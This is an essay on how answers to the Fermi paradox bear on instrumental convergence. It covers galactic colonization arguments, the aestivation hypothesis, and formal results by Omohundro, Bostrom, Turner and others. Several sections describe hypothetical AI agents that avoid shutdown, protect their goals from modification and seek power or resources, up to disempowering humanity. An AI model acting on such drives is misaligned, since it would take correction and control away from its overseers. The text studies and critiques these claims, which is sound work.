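# What non-expansionist answers to the Fermi paradox imply for instrumental convergence

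## The silent sky and the assumption that civilizations spread

The Fermi paradox is the tension between reasons to expect many old civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that even if only one in a billion gave rise to intelligence, the Galaxy would have produced hundreds of intelligent species. Most of them would have had a long head start on us. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, cites calculations that put the median age of the Galaxy's Earth-like planets at about 6.4 billion years, which makes them nearly two billion years older than the Earth. Yet astronomers have found no visitors, signals or rebuilt stars.

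The name "Fermi paradox" is a little unfair to Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 but never published anything on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, reviews the recollections of the others at the table and concludes that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. The phrase first appeared in print in 1977, two years after the argument it refers to.

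### Why one spreading civilization would be enough

That argument starts from what Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, calls "Fact A", that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Suppose a species sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later does the same. The frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years if nobody paused between trips, or in roughly twice that if the pauses were as long as the voyages. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, so any species that is willing and able to come but has not had time to must have set out within the last two million years, the last five-thousandth of the Galaxy's history. Hart thought that was too much of a coincidence. Fuel did not look like an obstacle either, because a fusion-powered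 ship would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to reach that speed and stop again.

Much slower travel does not explain the absence of aliens. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes as slow as the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star in the Galaxy within two billion years, about the typical Earth-like planet's head start on Earth.

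In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler considered machines instead of colonists. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds on arrival. The copies fly on to other stars and do the same, so the makers need to build only the first few. Gray quotes Tipler's estimate that such machines could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years with present-day rockets.

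Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that nobody sensible would build self-replicating probes. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they argued that unchecked exponential copying would turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within two million years, and that any species clever enough to build one would see the danger. That may be so, but their argument requires every capable species to be prudent, and it overlooks the possibility that a builder could limit the copying. Others have doubted that the probes would copy themselves accurately over so many generations. But *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that expansion continues despite some failures, as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

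Gray objects to the logic of Hart and Tipler's argument, which assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the settled worlds, and that the settlement would last for many millions of years. If any of these assumptions is false, there is no contradiction. This seems right, and it means that "paradox" is too strong a word, though a tension remains.

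The most durable argument in Hart's paper is that alien preferences explain Fact A only if they hold for every species at every stage of its history. The inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have preferred spiritual contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might not have, and the people of Procyon and Sirius might never have shared the preference. An account of why most civilizations stay unseen fails if even one does otherwise, which is called the non-exclusivity problem. Ćirković treats it as a matter of parsimony. For every civilization to destroy itself in a nuclear war, many separate causes would have to produce the same outcome, whereas one gamma-ray burst, a violent stellar explosion, could cause extinctions across a large part of the Galaxy.

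### From one galaxy to billions

Armstrong and Sandberg extend the argument to other galaxies by asking what humanity would need to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what a future civilization could plausibly build. They assume that technology can eventually copy whatever nature already does and that machines can take over any task.

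The first step is to build a power supply. Automated mines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and throw material into orbit, where factories take five years to turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back, which speeds up the mining. The growth is exponential, and on these assumptions Mercury is used up in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of independent collectors around the Sun, which captures a third of the Sun's output in this calculation.

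The payload is a 30-gram replicator, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg compare this very light device to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a large factory that makes more acorns. Their upper bound is 500 tons, the weight of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions.

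Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate an object with magnetic fields, get the probes up to speed. Each probe therefore carries fuel only for braking, and it flies straight to its target galaxy without stopping at others. At the two lower speeds, two probes per galaxy are enough. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so the plan uses forty per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's results for the 30-gram replicator are as follows, with distances converted to light-years.

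| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking engine and launch mass | Energy for all probes | Time at the swarm's full output | Farthest reach, in today's distances | Galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission, 35 tons | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 80% | fusion, 15 tons | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million |
| 99% | antimatter, 5 kg | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion |

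The six hours in the title refer to the fusion case. With the 500-ton replicator, the launches would take the swarm's full output for between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. The probes' reach is finite because the universe's expansion is accelerating and carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow.

The same equations, run backwards, give the number of galaxies from which a civilization could have reached the Milky Way by now. That number is 2.6 million if the civilizations set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they set out five billion years ago at 99 percent of the speed of light.

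Armstrong and Sandberg identify the weakest points in their analysis as the efficiency of the braking rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. If large dust grains were ten times more common than they assume, travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would become problematic. The replicator's 30-gram mass is a guess. But the margins are so wide that most of the guesses could be off by a factor of a thousand without changing the outcome, and Hart's argument only requires civilizations to spread through one galaxy.

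Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, strips the calculation down to three quantities: how often a galaxy gives rise to a self-propagating expansion, how fast the expansion moves, and the earliest date at which one can begin. With a speed of a tenth of light and a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, expanding civilizations fill half the universe by today if one galaxy in a million has ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. (What we may infer from our own existence is a harder matter, because the model lets no observers like us arise in regions that an expansion has already overrun.)

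Armstrong and Sandberg offer five reasons why a civilization able to spread might do so. Some of its members may wish to settle the universe. Others may wish to escape. The dominant group may send probes ahead to prevent both. Spreading widely also protects a civilization against supernovae and wars. Finally, a civilization with no use for other galaxies may still take them to keep others from doing so. Only the first reason requires anyone to want settlement for its own sake.

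They also remark that a civilization could do all this discreetly with little extra effort. Expansion means taking control of matter and energy beyond the home star system, whether or not anyone can see it. Visible expansion changes stars or galaxies enough for distant observers to detect it. A sky with no sign of such changes is evidence against visible expansion, but much weaker evidence against discreet expansion. Ćirković concedes that even the absence of alien artefacts in the Solar System is partly taken on faith, because there is so much space to search.

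### Three kinds of answer

Some explanations of the silent sky hold that nobody is there, because life or intelligence is extremely rare or because civilizations die young. Others hold that civilizations cannot reach us, because travel between the stars is too hard, machines do not last, or there has not been enough time. A third group holds that civilizations exist and have the means to spread, but do not visibly come. For example, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, proposes that old civilizations lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy.

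This section considers explanations in which civilizations do not visibly arrive. If the Galaxy is empty, or its inhabitants lack the means to spread, we can't infer from its silence what capable agents would do. There is a choice to explain only if some civilization could have spread and did not.

### Why instrumental convergence predicts expansion

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. An agent whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi has no fondness for electricity, but it will want a great deal of it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, argues that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is instrumental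 convergence. Survival is on the list, and so are better technology and more resources. (Formal tests of the idea, such as that of Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, are a separate matter.)

Almost any project goes better with more matter and energy, and nearly all of both is outside a civilization's home system. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, concludes that goal-seeking systems will have a motive to explore space and to reach each region first. A mature civilization, one whose technology is near the limits that physics sets, could also expand using very little of its own resources, because it has to build and launch only one successful self-replicating probe, whose copies continue the expansion. So expansion can be worthwhile even when each further star adds little value. Bostrom considers an agent that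 cares only about its home planet. It could still use distant resources to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to build defences around it. The expected result is a sphere of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until cosmic expansion puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that need many resources to build probes, and latecomers may find that others have already claimed everything. Bostrom also admits that nobody fully understands how powerful rivals complicate the reasoning. But he makes a fairly definite prediction that a mature civilization, considered as a single agent with no neighbours, would expand, and our observations of the sky do not obviously support it.

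### Three questions for every hypothesis

A hypothesis about why civilizations don't expand can rely on facts that constrain agents with many different goals, or on a premise about what civilizations want. Instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of final goals, not all of them, so a civilization that stays home because it only wants to contemplate is not a counterexample. To count against the claim, a hypothesis has to show that physics, the resources required or strategic considerations make expansion a poor means to most ends. Such a fact would also largely solve the non-exclusivity problem, because the same cause would act on every civilization. The hypotheses that would most weaken the prediction of expansion would therefore also best explain the silence.

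*Does the civilization still seek resources?* It could do so without our seeing it, by hoarding energy at home or by guarding distant stars without altering them. If the hypothesis proposes this, the convergent goal is intact, and we were wrong about how its pursuit would look from Earth.

Silence alone does not favour the account over its rivals, because an empty Galaxy would be just as silent. Observations can support an account only if it predicts something that its rivals do not. Hart complained that nobody had proposed a way to test any of the explanations based on alien motives.

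The contemplative people of Vega are a weak counterexample to instrumental convergence. They seek no resources only because they are assumed to have tastes that leave them nothing to spend resources on. A Galaxy full of such people would also look, from Earth, exactly like an uninhabited one.

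## What instrumental convergence claims and what supports it

The prediction that a mature civilization would expand comes from work on artificial agents. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced agents of almost any design would show the same few "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such agents would improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In a later essay for Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot, whose goal is harmless but gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because it would benefit from more computing power, chess books and tutors. Omohundro also expected such systems to scatter copies of themselves over a wide area, so that losing any one copy would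 matter less.

Bostrom kept the idea but objected to the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to file them.

Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis matters for the Fermi paradox because, on Bostrom's view, we can't explain the silence by assuming that every civilization gives up acquisitiveness as it grows more intelligent, though some may.

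Bostrom predicts a growing sphere of infrastructure for an agent with mature technology and no serious rivals. He also considers whether impatience would stop the expansion. An agent that discounts the future exponentially puts very little value on distant gains, and its territory can't grow faster than light. But it discounts the resources needed to launch a probe a hundred million years from now by the same factor as the gain, so it still has a reason to launch the probe when the time comes. This reason holds only if the gain follows soon after the launch. At a discount rate of one percent a year, a gain keeps about two thirds of its value over the 42-year flight to the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light. Over a two-million-year flight to another galaxy, it keeps almost none. Impatient agents might therefore fill a galaxy and stop there.

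Bostrom also lists reasons why an unrivalled agent might decline to develop some technology. The agent may have no use for it, have a final value that forbids it, or have made a binding promise not to develop it. It may also fear for its own stability, as a world government might avoid inventions that would help rebels. Probes that establish distant, independent colonies could be such an invention.

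Arbital's online reference entry *Instrumental convergence* gives an example relevant to the search for aliens. A traveller who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet can infer that somebody built it, even without knowing what it is for, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with so many purposes. The entry also warns that a strategy is not convergent merely because it beats doing nothing, since there may be a better alternative. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. It is hard to think of a better alternative to a strategy as general as "acquire resources", but the case for "rebuild the stars of the Galaxy where everyone can see" is less secure because that strategy is much more specific.

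### Usefulness, pursuit and pursuit without limit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation combines two claims that need separate arguments, and that the alarming conclusions people draw from it require a third. The usefulness claim is that more resources would help to achieve most goals. The pursuit claim is that capable agents with many different goals will seek resources. The unlimited pursuit claim is that they will do so without stopping, or at the expense of others. Thorstad's version of this last claim is about artificial agents seeking enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

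The fact that something would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad could use money for many ends but also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Nor does pursuing something mean pursuing it without limit. Most people want to be paid, but few will rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world.

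A civilization that runs on the energy of its own star and leaves other stars alone, though it could easily take them, is a counterexample only to the claim of unlimited pursuit. It is consistent with the usefulness claim, since the other stars might well have been useful to it, and with the pursuit claim, since it gathered the output of an entire star. A single case also proves little against unlimited pursuit, because refuting that claim would require showing that agents with many different goals stop acquiring resources.

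In space, a civilization could acquire resources without limit and without taking them from others. Thorstad won't rob a bank because the money belongs to other people, but an uninhabited star system has no owner. A civilization might still want to leave lifeless worlds as they are, but that is an additional assumption about its values. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against predictions of conquest than against predictions of expansion into an empty galaxy.

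### A choice between one outcome and three

Attempts to prove instrumental convergence mostly work by counting goals. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to three, from which the agent can take whichever it likes best. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and the agent goes left only if the best one is there. So three quarters of goals lead the agent to the right door, although none of them includes a preference for having options. With *k* outcomes on the right, the share is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 99.9 percent for a thousand outcomes.

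Now suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going through the right door subtracts *c* from the value of the outcome. The agent then goes right only if the best of the three outcomes beats the single one by more than *c*, which is true for a fraction 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4 of goals. The table gives this fraction for several values of *c* and shows the effect of other assumptions about goals.

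| Assumption | Share of goals that favour the right door |
|---|---|
| Independent values, no cost | 75% |
| Independent values, cost of 0.1 | 65% |
| Independent values, cost of 0.25 | 50% |
| Independent values, cost of 0.5 | 27% |
| Every agent values the three right-hand outcomes alike, no cost | 50% |
| A third of agents love the left-hand outcome above all, no cost | 50% |
| Each outcome has a 90% chance of being fully satisfactory and is otherwise worthless, tiny cost | 10% |

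Adding more outcomes on the right cannot fully offset a penalty *c* for going there. As the number of outcomes grows, the best of them approaches the top of the scale, and the share of goals that favour going right approaches 1 − *c*. A penalty of a quarter of the scale therefore deters about a quarter of goals even when the number of outcomes is very large.

The last three rows of the table involve little or no cost. If the three outcomes are variants of one thing and every agent values them alike, they amount to a single outcome and the advantage disappears. If a third of agents prefer the left-hand outcome to anything else, only the other two thirds can be tempted, and three quarters of two thirds is a half. Easily pleased agents are even harder to move. Nine in ten of them find all they want behind the left door, so the slightest cost keeps them there. (Bounded goals, whose value approaches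 a ceiling as resources grow, have a similar effect.)

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general version of the two-door result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step through a finite set of states and each action leads to other states with known probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects the rewards of the states it visits, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that does at least as well as any other.

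Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the total reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They leave out the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the total so that it stays finite for very patient agents. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and receives that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there gets the larger of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, so it has more power.

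The paper compares larger environments by relabelling states. If everything the agent could do from state A has a counterpart it could do from state B once the states are renamed, then B offers at least as many options. When any reward function's values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions give B more power as give A more power. By a second theorem, if two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, the action leading to the larger region is optimal at least as often across the shuffled versions. This holds however much the agent discounts the future. Shutdown is a state with no exits, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

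"Most" here means at least half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the figure to at least three quarters for the small environment in the earlier paper's example. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The theorems assume a finite environment, an agent that acts optimally, and goals that are sums of rewards for states. They don't distinguish realistic rewards from unrealistic ones. Turner and colleagues note that if all the reward is on the shutdown state, shutdown becomes the most powerful state. Difficulties that every agent faces also fit badly into this way of counting. If crossing interstellar space is hard for everyone, one can give the crossing a low reward, but shuffling the rewards then moves that low reward to other states.

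For the Fermi paradox, it matters more that the theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Accumulating resources can conflict with keeping options open. A civilization that turns a star into computers gives up its other possible uses, while one that only guards the star keeps them all.

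### Agents that strip regions they do not care about

The model in Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, is more relevant to expansion because it includes places and resources. Its universe consists of a finite number of regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions require particular resources, and some produce new ones. The model can represent space travel by making a region unreachable until the agent has gathered and used the resources needed for the journey. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions, each of which depends only on that region's final state.

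Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan within one region that may need resources to start but returns them and yields something extra, as solar panels generate more energy than it took to make them. Their first theorem says that if a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This shows only that the agent can take those resources without doing worse by its own goals.

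The second theorem is stronger. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A third theorem extends this to regions that the agent does care about. The agent will still take resources from such a region if the improvement elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that the region's own state could make to the agent.

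In the "Bit Universe" example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. It also changes any region it does care about, leaving at most one 0 there.

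Frank Tipler, who made the case for self-replicating probes in 1980, has since suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere does not matter, because an agent would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, and each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, the abundance of resources elsewhere does not explain why nobody has touched the Solar System.

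This reply depends on a simplified model. The agent optimizes perfectly and stands outside the physics of its universe. Delay doesn't matter to it, because only the final state counts. Other agents are only predictable parts of the environment, and it trades with them when it gains more from trade than from force. The second theorem does not apply when the agent can already do as well as possible without the region's resources, or when the plan never recovers the resources it used. Explanations of the silent sky that appeal to contentment or to the resources needed for travel concern cases that the model or the theorem does not cover.

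### Do random goals resemble real ones?

Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis by giving an imaginary agent random desires. Each way the world might turn out gets its own value, drawn independently and symmetrically around a common average. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to favour either one, even if one would bring it great wealth.

Biases do appear in other kinds of choice, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, while each of two others could lead to any of vastly many outcomes. The expected value of each gamble lies close to the average, because high and low values cancel out. The certain outcome is above the average half the time, so it is the best choice for about half of all desires, instead of the third expected without a bias. Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, and a bias towards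 acts that leave more choices for later, which resembles the two-door result. But there is no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including resources.

Applied to civilizations, instrumental convergence could imply either expansion or restraint. Spreading to other stars protects a civilization against local disasters, but it also creates distant colonies whose conduct nobody can foresee.

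Gallow's result depends heavily on the independent draws. An agent with Gallow's random desires that prizes a world with a million cathedrals is no more likely than any other to prize a world with a million and one. But the goals people usually discuss, such as digits of pi, paperclips or happy lives, rise in value with the amount, so more matter and energy will nearly always help. Gallow's result doesn't count against the thesis for these goals, though it does show that the thesis needs an assumption about what agents want. Thorstad similarly concludes that little about power-seeking follows without substantive assumptions about an agent's nature and motives, which seems right to me.

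Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support a dangerous form of convergence.

Thorstad objects to Turner and colleagues that counting options can prove too much. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything outside, and the theorem then implies that most agents would be tempted to go in and stay there. One can accept that conclusion, or reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same. But if the reply is right, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents do, and shutdown may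 be no less attractive for being a single state. Dreamland resembles some answers to the Fermi paradox, in which civilizations retreat into simulated worlds.

Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about that agent, because it acts on the values it has. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the numbers were swapped. But that person is not honest by luck, because people get their values from upbringing and moral learning, not from shuffling.

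This is a fair objection when we know how an agent came by its values. We know much less about alien civilizations, so we have to average over possible goals to some extent, but we need not treat every shuffle as equally likely. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to have motives connected with food, injury, reproduction and the protection of offspring. Most of these motives give an agent some use for more resources, so evolved goals may favour expansion more often than random ones.

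But evolved goals may not last. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a civilization could lose or gain an interest in expansion without any failure of reasoning. Gaining it could have more lasting effects, because a civilization that launches replicating probes and later regrets it may be unable to call them back.

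### When more power is better for almost any goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis on weaker assumptions. He models an agent that maximizes expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same numbers in a different order, that no assignment is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent of each other.

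Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of something bad to get there. All-purpose resources such as energy and computing power may extend the range in this way, although Tarsney admits that the claim involves a good deal of idealization.

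Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. Neither position is simply more powerful, because agents with different preferences choose differently. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding that outcome, rather than the second, where its chance of avoiding it is only 11/12. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of success is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

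The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option is better than absolute power for an expected-utility maximizer, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a real chance of such power than about agents in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having.

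A mature civilization with no neighbours is much closer to the first case, so the Fermi paradox is a better test of instrumental convergence than the behaviour of people or states. But Tarsney allows for agents whose prospects are already very good, or who would have to give up a great deal to gain more power. If a civilization cares only about its home system, it may have nearly absolute power over everything that matters to it before it launches any probes. Expanding into the rest of the Galaxy could then give it only the better planning and stronger defences that Bostrom describes, and whether it expands depends on whether those are worth even a small sacrifice.

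## The aestivation hypothesis of waiting for a colder universe

A civilization could control a large part of the universe and still be invisible to us if it was waiting for better conditions before using its resources. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some snails and frogs do. The aestivation hypothesis holds that old civilizations are sleeping through the present era because the universe is still too warm. Sandberg and colleagues proposed it in 2017 while working out the best possible outcome for a civilization, given what physics allows in the very far future, rather than while trying to explain the Fermi paradox.

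The aestivation hypothesis assumes instrumental convergence. The dormant civilizations want as many resources as they can get, and they are quiet only because a given amount of energy should support far more computing once the universe is colder.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Most of the energy that a computer turns into heat is waste that better engineering could avoid. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified a part that no engineering can avoid. To erase a bit, which means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before, a computer must give off at least this much energy as heat:

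*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and an erased bit has only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder (entropy) shrink, so the disorder that leaves the memory has to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. This minimum is the Landauer limit. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and an average modern computer uses millions of times more, according to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023). (The philosopher John Norton disputes Landauer's reasoning in *Hot Mess*, but both sides of the argument about aestivation accept the limit.)

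The limit applies only to steps that destroy information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid nearly all such steps. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory is blank again. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even a civilization that always computed this way would need some erasures, because the computer has to clear new memory before using it and correct the errors that heat and quantum effects introduce. Over a long enough time, these erasures exhaust any finite store of energy. The total computing a civilization can do therefore depends on how many erasures it gets from each joule, and that number doubles whenever the temperature halves.

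A refrigerator doesn't avoid this, they argue, because cooling something below the temperature of its surroundings takes work. The method that uses the least energy is to connect the computer to the coldest thing in nature. In the long run, that is the cosmic background radiation, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin.

### Where the factor of 10³⁰ comes from

The background radiation cools as the universe expands. Because the expansion is accelerating, distances will eventually grow exponentially, and the temperature will fall as

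*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ e^(−*Ht*)

where *T*₀ is the present temperature and *H* is the expansion rate. But there is a floor. A universe that expands in this way has a horizon from beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and the horizon itself gives off extremely faint radiation at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Once the background has cooled to that level, further waiting brings no gain.

A store of energy *E* pays for *E*/(*kT* ln 2) erasures. Only *T* changes with time, so the gain from waiting is the ratio of the two temperatures:

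2.7 K ÷ (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K) ≈ 10³⁰

Sandberg and colleagues estimate the wait at about 1.4 × 10¹² years. (Their final temperature implies that *H* is one part in 14.4 billion per year. Cooling by a factor of 10³⁰ would then take 69 times 14.4 billion years, or about 1.0 × 10¹² years, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.) With a multiplier of 10³⁰, the Earth's mass, converted entirely into energy in the far future, could power about a hundred times as many erasures as the whole observable universe could today.

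If a civilization computed continuously as the universe cooled, nearly all the value would come from the energy it used at the end of that trillion years, which is a short time compared with what follows. Energy used 33 billion years earlier supports only a tenth as much computation, and energy used 66 billion years earlier supports a hundredth.

In practice, a waiting civilization would not get the full factor of 10³⁰, because its own activity would keep it warm. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies, radiating its waste heat from the surface of a sphere about 160 million light-years in radius. Even if it used only one watt in total, its temperature would be 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, about ten billion billion times the floor. It could stay colder by working more slowly, but to get ten times as many erasures from the same store of energy, it would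 have to use that energy 10,000 times more slowly.

The table shows how many erasures a civilization could perform at different temperatures if it converted all the ordinary matter of a supercluster into energy. The later temperatures come from Sandberg and colleagues, and the numbers of erasures follow from the Landauer limit.

| When and how fast it spends the energy | Working temperature | Erasures | Gain over today |
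|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.7 K | 7 × 10⁸⁴ | none |
| Later, within 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| Later, over 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁻⁸ K | 2 × 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| Later, as slowly as the floor requires | about 10⁻³⁰ K | 2 × 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

Sandberg and colleagues print 10⁸⁰ erasures for the second row, which seems to be a slip. In the last row, the civilization has to pause for 10¹⁷ years after every erasure while the heat escapes. Sandberg and colleagues consider the third row more realistic. Its civilization runs on about the output of one large power station, but it takes far longer than the 10³³ or 10³⁴ years after which protons, and with them all ordinary matter, may decay. If they do decay, and the civilization can't store its energy in anything more durable, the gain is closer to the second row's 360,000. That would still be an excellent reason to wait,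 but only for about 185 billion years, by which time the background will be as cold as the civilization can keep itself.

The case for waiting doesn't depend much on the details of cosmology. If the universe's expansion ended by tearing everything apart, a civilization should use its energy before then, but probably still in the far future. If the cosmological horizon gave off no radiation, it should wait until matter began to decay or until its own heat became the main obstacle.

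### Six assumptions

For aestivation to explain the silence, Sandberg and colleagues need six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations mature much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes of space and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems, so that a whole civilization can follow one plan.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
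5. At least some mature civilizations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

If either of the first two assumptions is false, the silence has a simpler explanation, because no civilization is old enough to have reached us or none is able to. A billion-year head start would be ample time to dominate the local supercluster. "That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" admits that the third and fourth assumptions are hard to judge. It suggests that new technologies may destroy civilizations that can't coordinate, so most of those that survive can coordinate, and that colonies might keep to a plan made before launch even after losing contact with one another.

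The fifth assumption is weak as stated, because a single aestivating civilization would be enough if we happened to live inside its territory, though an explanation that makes our surroundings untypical is less convincing. The sixth matters most. It doesn't require anyone to hide, since a civilization that uses almost no energy in the present era emits almost nothing we could detect.

### Why sleepers would expand first

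Sandberg and colleagues cite Bostrom for the claim that more resources help with nearly all goals. If a civilization wants happiness, it can use resources to run more happy minds. If it wants knowledge, it can use them to produce and store more of it. Even if it values actions rather than results, Sandberg and colleagues also treat any action with a discernible effect as a kind of computing, because it changes information. A civilization that is unsure of its values also has reason to save enough resources to act on a different view later.

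These goals vary, but they all depend on computing. A civilization that prized living forests under real suns would lose by waiting, because the suns would go out. The aestivation paper acknowledges that if a goal can be met by turning energy into value without computing, the temperature no longer matters and the hypothesis fails for anyone with that goal.

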